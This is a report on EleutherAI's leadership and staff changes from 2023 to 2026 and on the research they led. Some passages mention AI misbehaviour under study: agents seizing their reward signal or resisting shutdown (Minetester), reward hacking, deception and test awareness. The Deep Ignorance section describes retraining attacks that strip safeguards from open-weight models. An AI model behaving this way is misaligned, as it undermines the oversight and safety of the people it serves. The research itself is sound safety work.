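# EleutherAI staff arrivals and departures since its 2023 incorporation

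## Who ran EleutherAI when it became an institute, and what did they plan?

EleutherAI is a non-profit research institute that studies large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. By its own account, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it in July 2020 as a server on the chat platform Discord, for people who wanted to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3 in the open. EleutherAI recalled on its first anniversary that the server opened as "LibreAI" and was renamed soon afterwards. Its volunteers assembled the Pile, a large collection of training text, and then released a series of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The biggest, GPT-NeoX-20B, came out in early 2022 and was for a time the world's largest open-source language model.

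In early 2023 the group incorporated as the EleutherAI Institute. Much of its work since then has been in interpretability, which studies how a trained model computes its outputs internally, and alignment, which studies how to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Interpretability in particular requires reading a model's parameters, or changing them and observing the effect. OpenAI did not release GPT-3's parameters, so people who wanted to do that kind of work on a large model in 2020 more or less had to build one first.

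### The founders' exits

Leahy and Black had stopped running EleutherAI by the time it became an institute. EleutherAI announced the change in early March 2023 and reported in the same post that three groups of researchers had left to start their own organisations. Leahy and Black had founded Conjecture, which does alignment research. Louis Castricato had started CarperAI, a lab for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Tanishq Abraham had started MedARC, which applies language models and similar systems to biomedicine.

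Of these four people, only Leahy gave reasons in the post. Leahy wrote that AI was advancing rapidly, that the alignment problem was "still far from being solved", and that Conjecture now needed Leahy's full attention. EleutherAI gave no dates for the moves and did not mention Gao, the third founder, who went to OpenAI. Gao was still signing work under EleutherAI's name in October 2022, so the two affiliations may well have overlapped.

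"Left" is a strong word for CarperAI's separation from EleutherAI. Five months earlier, *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) described it as a research lab within EleutherAI, and Castricato was one of the paper's five authors. CarperAI began as a project inside the community, took a name, and later became separate. Other groups grew out of the server in much the same way, including OpenBioML, which started as a spinoff server for work on protein folding.

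These exits were part of EleutherAI's stated case for incorporating. According to the announcement, many core members had taken jobs elsewhere or founded companies, and the biggest obstacle to the group's research was that most contributors could not keep up "cutting-edge AI research on the side" of a forty-hour working week. There is decent evidence that this was a real problem. Phang and colleagues had already complained in 2022, in a paper otherwise enthusiastic about the volunteer model, that people joined projects eagerly, then drifted off, delivered late or did not deliver at all. So the loss of people helped to bring the institute about, before EleutherAI had any staff.

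### New leaders and their backers

Stella Biderman announced the new leadership on Reddit, under the username StellaAthena. She would be executive director and head of research, Curtis Huebner would be head of alignment, and Shivanshu Purohit would be head of engineering. All three were long-time contributors from the server.

A board of directors was to guide them. EleutherAI named two members, Leahy and Colin Raffel, a machine-learning researcher then at the University of North Carolina. Leahy thus gave up management but kept a formal tie to the organization. The NonProfit Times called the board a "board of advisers", but EleutherAI called its members "directors", a distinction that matters because only directors are legally responsible for a non-profit.

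Biderman thanked six donors: Stability AI, the start-up behind the image generator Stable Diffusion; Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models; CoreWeave and Lambda Labs, which rent out computing power; Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub; and Canva, which makes design software. Phang and colleagues had already acknowledged four of them for money or computing in 2022, so only Hugging Face and Canva were new. Hugging Face seems to have mattered most to the timing. Biderman told TechCrunch that talks about a non-profit began after Hugging Face approached the group, in an interview that the Lebanese broadcaster LBCI reprinted as *Stability AI, Hugging Face and Canva back new AI research nonprofit* (2023).

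The same article raised the concern that venture-backed companies might steer the research they paid for. Biderman answered that EleutherAI did not develop models at the behest of commercial entities, and that having several sponsors made it more independent than having one would. Her argument is reasonable if the money was spread fairly evenly, but outsiders cannot tell because the published donor list doesn't include amounts. Donors and governance also overlapped somewhat, since Raffel held a second post as a faculty researcher at Hugging Face, according to the Vector Institute's speaker profile *Colin Raffel*.

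### The research plan

EleutherAI said in its announcement of the institute that it had started training large models because researchers needed hands-on access to something like GPT-3 and had no other way to get it. By 2023 other organisations were releasing such models, so EleutherAI planned to turn to the research it had wanted the models for "to begin with", on interpretability, alignment and learning dynamics (how a model's abilities and internal structure change during training). It also promised more alignment and interpretability projects during 2023 and closer ties with other alignment researchers. EleutherAI posted the same text on LessWrong, a forum where many of those researchers publish.

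When a reader on Reddit asked whether EleutherAI would stop training language models, Biderman replied that it would not. She wrote that the group had once thought the best way to reach its goals was to concentrate almost exclusively on training large models, but no longer thought so. Eric Hallahan, another contributor, added that EleutherAI would still train its own models where there was a clear research case, and that people should expect models designed for particular research needs rather than general use. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* said the researchers would work on other things "instead of developing new models", which goes further than anything Biderman or Hallahan wrote. Biderman also told TechCrunch that EleutherAI would likely continue to focus on language models built along the same lines as ChatGPT.

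Purohit told The NonProfit Times that the group was analysing models as they trained, probing them to find out what each part learns, and trying to extract what Purohit called latent knowledge. Extracting latent knowledge means recovering what a model internally represents as true, rather than what it answers when someone asks it to be truthful. Purohit thought the method would matter most once models became capable enough to deceive people.

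Lack of money, as well as principle, probably led EleutherAI to stop trying to build the largest open models. It had once planned to release a model about the size of GPT-3, roughly nine times as large as GPT-NeoX-20B, but shelved it for technical and funding reasons, according to LBCI's reprint. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025), Biderman said EleutherAI no longer tried to build the largest open models because others were doing it and had far higher budgets. Without funding limits, EleutherAI might have kept building bigger models alongside the research, but it is hard to know.

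EleutherAI committed itself to interpretability and alignment in March 2023, before most of its hires and departures as an institute. Its interest in both was older. In 2022, Phang and colleagues listed interpretability among the group's research topics, with results not yet published, and traced its concern with alignment back to its founding. Someone who joined the institute later to lead one of these fields therefore did not bring the field to EleutherAI, but may have decided a great deal about which questions the institute studied and which methods it used.

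### Who were the "over twenty"?

The announcement's most quoted figure is that "over twenty of our regular contributors are now working full-time doing research". EleutherAI did not say who employed them.

The Decoder reported that 20 scientists could now work full-time "for EleutherAI", and the NonProfit Times wrote that the new institute would allow more than 20 contributors to work full time on their research. Either report may be right about some of the twenty, but it seems doubtful that either is right about all of them. In her TechCrunch interview, Biderman described a full-time staff as something that incorporation would allow the group to build, which suggests that the twenty were not all on the payroll yet. Biderman herself also worked for the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. LBCI's reprint introduced her as an AI researcher there, and two months later Weights & Biases' *Stella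 Biderman*, the page for a podcast interview, still listed her as both executive director of EleutherAI and lead scientist at Booz Allen.

Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, named Eleuther among the communities then turning into independent foundations in Weights & Biases' *Emad Mostaque*, an interview from November 2022. He said that Stability AI gave people there "employment and benefits and equity". He was speaking loosely and gave no number, and the transcript is machine-made or hurried. Still, his remark suggests that at least some EleutherAI researchers were Stability AI employees a few months before the institute existed. "Over twenty" therefore most likely counts regulars who had found full-time research work somewhere, some paid by Stability AI and others already or soon to be paid by the institute.

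EleutherAI now says it has 15 full- and part-time staff. The earlier figure of "over twenty" counted contributors who worked full-time, whether for EleutherAI or anyone else, so the institute may not have shrunk.

Counting EleutherAI's staff from the outside is difficult. According to a paper by Phang and colleagues, EleutherAI had no formal membership in 2022. Participation was voluntary and unpaid, and people were members if they considered themselves members. Three of the paper's five authors listed both EleutherAI and a university as affiliations. An EleutherAI affiliation on a paper from those years therefore doesn't show that the author was employed there. EleutherAI gained employees when it incorporated but did little to set them apart, and it still describes its Discord server as a place that "does not strongly differentiate between employees, volunteers, and collaborators at other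 institutions". This is deliberate, and Biderman has long compared EleutherAI to a research institute with open doors, where anyone can wander in, listen to a meeting and speak up.

Estimates of how many other people take part vary enormously, depending on how involved someone must be to count. A Reddit user put the server at more than 20,000 members in March 2023, with about 3,000 online. The Chronicle of Philanthropy wrote in February 2025 of hundreds of volunteer researchers. EleutherAI itself now speaks of "a dozen or so" regular volunteers and external collaborators. All three could be accurate, so staff arrivals and departures can't be inferred from who posts on the server or signs EleutherAI's papers. A named role on a staff page, or a statement by the person or the employer, is much better evidence.

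### Biderman's post, the board and the accounts

By that standard, Biderman is the only person who has held a leadership post continuously from 2023 to the present. In May 2023 she appeared on the Changelog podcast episode *ANTHOLOGY — Open source AI* with both of her original titles. Later that year she addressed the US Senate's AI Insight Forum as executive director, in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*. She asked for public money for open research and presented EleutherAI as the only non-profit in the country with expertise in training very large language models, although it had announced a turn towards other questions some months earlier. She was leading the institute in early 2025, when The Chronicle of Philanthropy interviewed her. EleutherAI's *Staff* page now lists only her under "Leadership", with the title of executive director but not "head of research".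 Neither Huebner nor Purohit is on the page.

Biderman's long tenure also helps to explain why EleutherAI is still a non-profit. She told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that she had turned down a prominent venture capitalist who promised to raise $100 million if the institute's leaders gave up its charitable status. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies had hired away EleutherAI employees, according to the same article. Full-time salaries therefore solved the problem of the forty-hour week but left the institute competing with much richer employers.

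It is unclear whether EleutherAI's board has changed, because its staff page and current description of itself list no directors. The two directors it named in 2023, Leahy and Raffel, have since changed jobs, but they may still be on the board. Leahy ran Conjecture until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a non-profit concerned with extinction risk from AI, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*. Raffel has moved to the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute and remains at Hugging Face, according to the Canadian research organisation CIFAR. A conference biography, RAISE Summit's *Emad Mostaque*, lists Mostaque as a member of EleutherAI's board too. If that is correct, the former head of a founding donor became a director at some point. But speakers often supply such biographies themselves, and EleutherAI has not listed Mostaque on its own pages, so the claim needs better support.

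The institute's tax returns should answer several of these questions, since most US charities of its size file a yearly Form 990 that includes the number of employees and the names of directors. The nearest substitute is *Eleutherai Institute*, a listing by the bookkeeping company Holdings. It gives revenue of $2.8 million and assets of $845,000, without stating the year, and dates the tax-exemption ruling to November 2023. The revenue figure fits the annual budget of under $3 million reported in The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The listing has no headcount, directors' names or Form 990 data.

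## Who led interpretability and alignment, and what became of each?

When EleutherAI became an institute in March 2023, it announced a head of alignment, Curtis Huebner, but no head of interpretability. By December 2026, Nora Belrose was head of interpretability, and nobody on the staff page had the title of head of alignment.

### Belrose and the Open Philanthropy grant

Belrose had already published with FAR AI, a non-profit that does AI safety research. Its page *Nora Belrose* lists a 2022 software package for training AI systems to imitate demonstrations and a January 2023 paper on an attack that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, by tricking it into serious blunders. By mid-March 2023, Belrose listed both FAR AI and EleutherAI as affiliations in Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues' *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). There seems to be no public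 statement of when she joined the staff or became head of interpretability.

In November 2023 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on risks from advanced AI, recommended $2,642,273 for EleutherAI to support Belrose's interpretability research and let her hire researchers to assist her. Open Philanthropy gave the term as four years, but Biderman gave it as three in a forum comment. The grant comes to about $660,000 a year over four years or $880,000 over three, and EleutherAI's whole annual budget was under $3 million in early 2025. A three-year grant would be running out about now, while a four-year one would last until late 2027.

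This grant is the clearest documented link between one person and what EleutherAI studies. The funder named the researcher, the field and the plan to hire before most of the resulting papers were written. But interpretability was already in the institute's 2023 plan, and Biderman recalled that the funder's staff were interested in the group's recent work, including the tuned lens. The grant paid for more of that work and let Belrose choose who would do it.

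### Who worked with Belrose

The staff page lists two researchers alongside Belrose on the interpretability team, Gonçalo Paulo and David Johnston. EleutherAI doesn't say which salaries the grant covers, but *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) thanks Open Philanthropy for funding the work. Belrose's co-authors also changed after the grant. ML Anthology's *Belrose, Nora* page lists six papers from 2024 to 2026. Paulo co-wrote four of them, and Johnston co-wrote another, on detecting unusual internal behaviour in "quirky" models, which researchers train to give wrong answers in certain circumstances. Belrose's papers from 2022 and 2023 on that page had other co-authors, mostly from the Go project.

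Alex Mallen, who once described himself in a forum profile as a researcher at EleutherAI with Belrose, has left. He is now a member of technical staff at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, according to *Alex Mallen*, a profile from the research training programme MATS. He does not appear to have given a date or reason for the move. His subject has also changed, and in spring 2026 he was posting about reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well in training without doing what its developers wanted.

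It is unclear whether Lucia Quirke was ever an EleutherAI employee. ML Anthology's *Quirke, Lucia* lists a 2024 paper with Belrose and Mallen on how neural networks learn, and Paulo and colleagues thanked Quirke and Johnston for reviewing their manuscript. Quirke is not on the staff page now, and it is unclear what Quirke has done since.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens is a tool for seeing how a language model arrives at its next word. A model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers called the hidden state. At the end, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. In 2020 a blogger known as nostalgebraist tried doing that conversion at earlier layers. This "logit lens" worked reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several later models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, which EleutherAI had trained,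 it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. On two other models, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the token the model had been given.

Belrose and colleagues attributed part of the trouble to layers representing the same information in different ways. To correct for this, they trained a matrix A and a vector b for each layer, and replaced the hidden state h with Ah + b before converting it into a prediction. They kept the model frozen and trained A and b to bring each early prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction, which makes the lens less likely to learn things that the model hasn't.

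They tested the method on models of up to 20 billion parameters, the size of GPT-NeoX-20B, and found it more accurate than the logit lens throughout. They also deleted the directions in the hidden state that most influenced the lens, and found that these tended to have an unusually large influence on the model's output too. This is decent evidence that the lens picks up something the model uses. They also used the sequence of early predictions to detect prompt injections (malicious instructions inserted into a model's input), often with near-perfect accuracy.

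The method shows what a model would have predicted at each layer but reveals little about which information led to that prediction. The team spent much of the grant period on this second problem.

### Labelling millions of features

Individual neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because each one often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that represents the model's internal activity as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features respond to something a person can name, such as percentage signs or adverbs of frequency. But an autoencoder can have millions of features, too many to label by hand.

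Paulo and colleagues used language models to label features. They ran 10 million tokens of text through the model they were studying and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they then showed Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, 40 short passages with the active tokens marked and asked it to describe the feature. Labelling a million features this way would cost about $200.

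Most of the paper is about checking whether the labels are right. In the "detection" test, a second model reads the label and some new passages and judges which passages activate the feature. In "fuzzing", it judges whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. Both cost roughly $600 to $700 per 100,000 features with a Llama model, much more than labelling. The older method, in which a model predicts how strongly the feature activates at every token, costs at least five times as much. The team also had people rate 81 labels, and fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with their ratings, compared with 0.60 for the older method and 0.59 for detection. This seems good enough for sorting labels in bulk, but it doesn't justify trusting any particular label.

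Labels based only on the passages that activate a feature most strongly were precise but did not describe its weaker activations. Earlier evaluations often failed to detect this because they tested labels on similarly strong examples.

Most of these tests also check only whether a label predicts when a feature is active. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but no simple description covers the inputs that activate it. They therefore added a test that strengthens a feature and measures whether its label fits the resulting text. Features that scored poorly on the ordinary tests tended to do slightly better on this one.

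The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, and the team released its code as a library, delphi. PyPI, the public index of Python software, lists it with five other EleutherAI packages, including one for training sparse autoencoders and one for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data. Other researchers have since tried to improve on labels that a model writes in a single attempt. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had AI agents propose competing explanations of a feature and test them against specially written prompts, which produced better explanations than a single attempt did.

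### Do the features depend on chance?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) then raised a more basic doubt about features. A sparse autoencoder starts training from random numbers, which a "seed" determines. If a model really contains one fixed set of features, autoencoders with different seeds should find roughly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training pairs of autoencoders on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the seed.

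The order of the features in an autoencoder is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose used a standard matching algorithm to pair each feature in one autoencoder with its best counterpart in the other. Each feature has one set of weights for detecting it and another for writing it back into the model's activity. They counted a feature as shared only if both sets led to the same counterpart and both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (identical directions score 1). By that standard, two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each shared only 42% of them on the smallest model they tried from Pythia, EleutherAI's suite for studying training. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, the figure was 30%.

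The choice of 0.7 as the cut-off probably doesn't determine the result, because similarities fell into two distinct groups, one of close matches and one of rather unrelated pairs. Even with nine autoencoders trained from different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger autoencoders. An older design was more stable than the TopK design that had become the state of the art.

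Many of the unmatched features were interpretable, so they were not just noise. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder gives one useful way of dividing up a model's internal activity, and that its output shouldn't be treated as a complete list of what the model uses. The finding was awkward for a team that had just built tools to label millions of such features, though it doesn't make the labels wrong. Some safety researchers had hoped to list every feature in a model to verify, for example, that it would never lie, but a list that changes this much with the seed can't support such a guarantee. The ICLR conference published the paper in 2026.

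### Huebner's alignment programme

Huebner set out a separate programme in *Alignment Research @ EleutherAI*, a post published on EleutherAI's blog on 3 May 2023. Huebner wrote that alignment had become so important to much of the leadership that all the founders, not just Leahy, had left to work on it full-time.

The programme was deliberately loose. Huebner thought alignment was still too unsettled for anyone to commit to one grand strategy, because researchers kept finding fundamental flaws in promising ideas. EleutherAI would choose projects that its volunteers were enthusiastic about, that would not on balance increase the risk of an AI catastrophe, and that it was unusually well placed to do or that others had neglected. Six months before the Open Philanthropy grant, EleutherAI named interpretability as one direction and said that most of its recent effort had arguably gone there.

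The other main direction was what Huebner called value specification in embedded agents. An AI agent acts in the same world as the people and machinery meant to correct it, so it can interfere with them. In the classic example, an agent seizes control of its reward signal instead of doing the task the reward was meant to encourage. Huebner acknowledged that no deployed system had shown the problem, but expected that more capable ones might.

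To study it, Huebner and four co-authors built Minetester, which EleutherAI introduced in July 2023. It turns Minetest, an open-source game engine similar to Minecraft, into a place to train AI agents. The group could change anything in Minetest, down to the game's physics, whereas Minecraft is closed-source and the existing research tools depended on old code that was hard to modify. EleutherAI's project page, *Alignment MineTest*, describes a particular interest in corrigibility, meaning an agent's willingness to let its operators update it or shut it down. The group hoped to produce corrigibility failures in ordinary agents and then find ways to prevent them.

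The group got only as far as training an agent to chop wood. A standard training algorithm failed at first because the agent moved at random and almost never hit a tree. The agent learned after the group reduced the number of available actions and added rewards for being near a tree or having one in view.

The researchers next tried to work out how the agent steered. Mirroring a screenshot reversed the agent's preferred turning direction. The agent still turned correctly at night, when trees are brighter than their surroundings, so it wasn't simply steering by light and dark. They found a neuron that seemed to detect trees and confirmed that it influenced turning. But they could not explain the whole network even for an agent this simple, so the planned work on subtler failures was bound to be difficult. The group listed multi-agent support and more sophisticated agents as next steps, and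 the project page still describes the work as being at an early stage, with the corrigibility experiments yet to come.

Huebner's next post on the blog, written with Irina Bejan and dated 31 October 2024, described a project by EleutherAI and OpenMined, which makes software for analysing private data. The two organisations wanted to show that an outside evaluator could inspect a developer's training data without seeing it. The evaluator wrote search code using mock data with the same structure. The developer reviewed the code, ran it on the real data and released only a summary of the results.

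For the trial, EleutherAI hosted over 200,000 documents, including some from a biology collection supplied by the UK's AI Safety Institute. The evaluator searched them for three fairly harmless microbes as stand-ins for dangerous ones. The procedure worked, but the keyword search was crude. The search for the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* found 79% of the relevant documents, and 79% of its results were relevant. The search for influenza found 57% of the relevant documents, and only about a fifth of its results were relevant.

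That post is the last dated public record of Huebner's work at EleutherAI. Huebner is no longer on the staff page, but neither Huebner nor the institute appears to have published a departure notice, so the date and reason are not known. It is also unclear when alignment stopped being a separate programme. An older version of EleutherAI's website, carrying a post from May 2026, still lists "Alignment" as its own research area in the menu, but the page has a 2023 copyright notice, so the menu may have been out of date. The current staff page lists "open-weight safety" and "behavioral safety" under the interpretability team.

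### Safety work after Huebner

In EleutherAI's largest recent safety study, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether developers could keep dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models by removing it from the training data. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can filter its inputs and outputs. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it, and a few hundred steps of further training are usually enough to remove the safeguards.

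Their filter had two stages. The first searched for about 6,000 terms typical of papers relevant to biological weapons, and passed the roughly 90% of documents that contained fewer than two of them. In the full version, a small AI classifier then screened the rest for removal. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training. The team trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. Since only the data differed, they could attribute differences in the models' knowledge to the filter.

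They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. The filtered models scored close to chance on some versions of the test. The paper reports no loss of unrelated abilities, but EleutherAI's blog post on the study, *Deep Ignorance*, mentions a slight drop in general knowledge with the strictest filter.

The team then attacked its own models by training them on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material over 10,000 steps. The filtered models improved but still did worse than the unfiltered one, and they resisted the training more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards. In the conference version, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) also report that further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative method that scrambles a model's internal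 activity when a dangerous topic appears. The same training did not restore any of the filtered models' missing knowledge.

However, when the researchers put the relevant text in the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking helped there, but no defence they tried withstood an attacker who combined retraining with supplied documents. The models were also small and, by design, not competitive with others of their size, so the experiments don't show whether a much more capable model could work out the missing facts from general biology. Whether filters can reliably find hazardous material without discarding a lot of good science is also unsettled. *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, a call for proposals from the AI company Thinking Machines, cites the study and lists this as an open problem.

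EleutherAI's staff page now groups this kind of work under Belrose's team, but the best-known example, this paper, came from elsewhere in EleutherAI and from a government partner. Only three of the paper's ten authors, Kyle O'Brien, Quentin Anthony and Stella Biderman, gave EleutherAI as their affiliation. The other seven were at the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), and two of those were also at the University of Oxford. Nobody from the interpretability team was an author, though the blog post acknowledges discussions with Belrose. O'Brien, the joint first author, was partly funded by a Cambridge fellowship and is not on the current staff page.

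EleutherAI now says its safety programme builds safeguards that survive retraining and studies failures such as deception, sycophancy and models' awareness of being tested. This work mostly concerns language models, whereas Minetester was explicitly for other kinds of agents. The institute also runs an Open-Weight Pretraining Safety Accelerator with FAR.AI, which Belrose had published with before 2023. EleutherAI has said almost nothing publicly about who leads the accelerator or what it has funded.

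## Who led evaluation and model training, and what happened when they moved on?

Hailey Schoelkopf, Lintang Sutawika, Quentin Anthony and Shivanshu Purohit did much of EleutherAI's evaluation and training work around the time it became an institute. Only Anthony is still on the staff page, and he now has another main job. Baber Abbasi, a newer maintainer, took over evaluation, but there is no equally obvious successor for training.

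### What the Evaluation Harness does

The Evaluation Harness is EleutherAI's open-source software for running standard tests on language models. It includes more than 60 academic benchmarks, according to PyPI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness*. Hundreds of papers have used it, as have companies such as NVIDIA and Cohere, and Hugging Face built its Open LLM Leaderboard, a popular ranking of open models, on it. A small change to the harness can therefore alter many published scores.

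For most multiple-choice tests, the harness calculates how likely the model is to continue the question with each possible answer, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. Chat services generally don't provide these probabilities, so the harness can't test them this way, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lm-eval*, a copy of the project's release notes. In other tests, the model writes an answer and the harness searches the text for the final result.

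The second method can badly underestimate a model, because a right answer gets no credit if the harness doesn't recognise its format. EleutherAI's *Releases* records an example from version 0.4.2. After a contributor changed some prompts and the rules for finding answers, the score of Orca 2, a Microsoft model, rose from 0% to 42% on one version of a reasoning test, without any retraining. A similar fix, also without retraining, raised a score on English maths problems from 0% to 50%.

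Mistakes in preparing the questions matter too. *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026) lists two that contributors fixed in May 2026. One deleted anything in square brackets from the answers to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, which could garble mathematical expressions. The other left out the body of questions in RACE, a reading test.

Even without bugs, there is often more than one reasonable way to ask a question. An evaluator can show the model a list of lettered options and ask for a letter, or leave out the list and compare the probabilities of the full answers. A weak model may do much better on the second version because it doesn't have to match answers to letters. The maintainers therefore use the procedure that people who train models broadly agree on, if there is one. Otherwise they use a clear official implementation or, failing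 that, whatever procedure people who evaluate models agree on. If none of these exists, they choose among the common versions. They discourage comparing scores across papers but expect people to do it anyway, and the rules are meant to limit the harm.

Maintaining the harness is therefore partly a research job. Maintainers have to decide what counts as the same test, and thousands of small decisions like that affect which models look good.

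### Schoelkopf and Pythia

Schoelkopf started as a volunteer. According to her September 2024 CV, she worked from March to November 2022 with BigScience, the international collaboration that built the multilingual model BLOOM. She became a research scientist at EleutherAI in September 2022, several months before it became an institute and while she was still an undergraduate at Yale.

Schoelkopf and Stella Biderman were joint first authors on the paper that introduced Pythia, which came out in April 2023, a month before Schoelkopf graduated. Pythia is a family of models of different sizes, the largest with 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI published copies of each model saved at many points during training, along with the order of the training data. Researchers can, for instance, compare a small Pythia model after 100,000 training steps with the finished one. EleutherAI had promised this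 kind of research model when it became an institute, and much of its interpretability work has since used Pythia.

Schoelkopf also led the large-scale training for Llemma, an open model for mathematics. The team continued training an existing model, which costs far less than starting from scratch. She contributed to GPT-NeoX, EleutherAI's software for training large models across many processors, and was co-lead maintainer of the harness. It is unusual for one person to be so involved in both building and testing models, and her departure affected both.

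Schoelkopf now works at Anthropic, though there seems to be no public statement of when she started. She was one of three people who signed the notes for version 0.4.5 of the harness, which Safety CLI's *Lm-eval* dates to 8 October 2024. She didn't sign the next release, and her only change in it was to a file that sets who reviews proposed code. This looks like a handover and would fit a move in late 2024, but it is weak evidence because people can stop maintaining software some time before or after they change jobs. Her personal website still describes her as a research scientist at EleutherAI, but its latest news is from August 2024.

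The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Anthropic had hired away EleutherAI employees by February 2025, and Schoelkopf may be one of them. She has not said why she moved, and pay is one of several plausible reasons.

### Sutawika's move to Carnegie Mellon

Sutawika helped run the harness with Schoelkopf, and the two gave a tutorial on evaluation at the ICML conference in July 2024. They also did much of the work on version 0.4.0, a major rewrite that let people define a new test in a short configuration file instead of writing a program. The configuration files probably did more than anything else to help the project survive their departures, because outsiders could add tests without knowing how the rest of the code worked.

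Sutawika is now a PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University, working on training methods for tasks that take a model many steps. Sutawika's website describes the earlier role as "a contributor at EleutherAI", which could mean paid or unpaid work, and gives no date for the move. The citation for a harness release of 4 August 2025 (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2025, *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*) already lists Carnegie Mellon as Sutawika's affiliation.

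Sutawika was still signing release notes in about March 2025 and may have been a student by then. Sutawika is also an author of the 2025 paper on the Common Pile, EleutherAI's openly licensed collection of training text. People can leave EleutherAI's daily work and still contribute.

### Abbasi and the pace of releases

Baber Abbasi was working on the harness well before the other two stepped back. Abbasi signed the version 0.4.4 release notes with them and has published the releases since version 0.4.5. By version 0.4.9, in mid-2025, the notes were unsigned. EleutherAI's staff page now lists Abbasi as a member of technical staff on its natural language processing team, whose work includes evaluation.

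The lists of individual changes are a better guide to who does the work than the formal citations. The May 2026 citation still names Sutawika and Schoelkopf first, as earlier ones did, probably because the order reflects contributions over the project's whole life. Abbasi made half of the 16 fixes that Sutawika and colleagues describe in version 0.4.10, and ten of about 60 changes in version 0.4.12, including a substantial rewrite of the code that loads tests.

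Outside contributors made most of the other changes. Version 0.4.12 had 26 first-time contributors, one of whom made 13 changes, more than Abbasi did. These counts are crude because a one-line correction counts as much as a rewrite of a large part of the program. Outsiders seem to supply most of the new tests and connections to other software, while Abbasi does much of the work on the core that everyone depends on. Some outsiders also work for companies with an interest in the harness. Kiersten Stokes, a developer at IBM, improved its support for IBM's AI service.

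The interpretability researchers have also used the harness in their own work. In about March 2025, Lucia Quirke, who had published with Nora Belrose, added a way to test a model while strengthening one of its internal features. This lets researchers check whether changing a feature damages the model's general abilities.

Releases appear to have slowed since early October 2024. In the notes for version 0.4.4, the three maintainers said they planned to publish roughly one release a month. They published three between July and early October 2024, or about one every six weeks. Judging by the version numbers, there were ten more in the almost 23 months from then until version 0.4.13, at the end of August 2026, or about one every ten weeks.

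| Version | Date | Who signed or published it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4.3 | July 2024 | Schoelkopf and Sutawika signed |
| 0.4.5 | 8 October 2024 | Schoelkopf, Sutawika and Abbasi signed |
| 0.4.8 | about March 2025 | Abbasi and Sutawika signed |
| 0.4.9.1 | 4 August 2025 | Abbasi published |
| 0.4.12 | 11 May 2026 | Abbasi prepared the release |
| 0.4.13 | 31 August 2026 | not stated |

Releases have become less frequent than in the summer of 2024, and the monthly plan didn't last. The departures don't fully explain this, because there was also a long gap before version 0.4.3, announced "at long last" in its release notes, while Schoelkopf and Sutawika were both in charge. Releases have also become a worse measure of activity, because the team has been preparing a much larger update. A preview of version 0.5 on PyPI has named prompt formats, which let users run the same test in several versions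 by changing one word in a command. It also has a new system for scoring answers. This is a direct attempt to deal with the old problem of small differences changing results.

The software has done fine, but it is harder to say whether EleutherAI's research on evaluation has. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), the institute's main paper on the subject, lists Biderman, Schoelkopf and Sutawika as joint first authors. Two of the three have since moved on, and a good software maintainer can't necessarily replace them as researchers.

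### Anthony and the arithmetic of training

Anthony was a PhD student at Ohio State University when he joined EleutherAI. The group was having trouble spreading the training of GPT-NeoX-20B across hundreds of processors, a problem close to his research. In a 2023 Latent Space interview, *The Mathematics of Training LLMs*, he recalled that he "jumped in" to help and then kept getting drawn into other projects.

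According to his August 2023 CV, Anthony had been head of high-performance computing since January 2022. He led work on GPT-NeoX and tuned the systems that trained Pythia. He was also a core contributor to a grant that EleutherAI held jointly with Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, for computing time at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The grant came from INCITE, a US government programme that gives researchers access to its supercomputers. The grant led to a set of open models called RedPajama-INCITE and a paper on how to keep training a model on new data. A small non-profit needs someone who can get an unfamiliar supercomputer working, because it can't use donated computing time otherwise.

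Anthony, Biderman and Schoelkopf wrote down some of what they had learned in "Transformer Math 101", a blog post from April 2023. Its central rule estimates how much computation it takes to train a language model:

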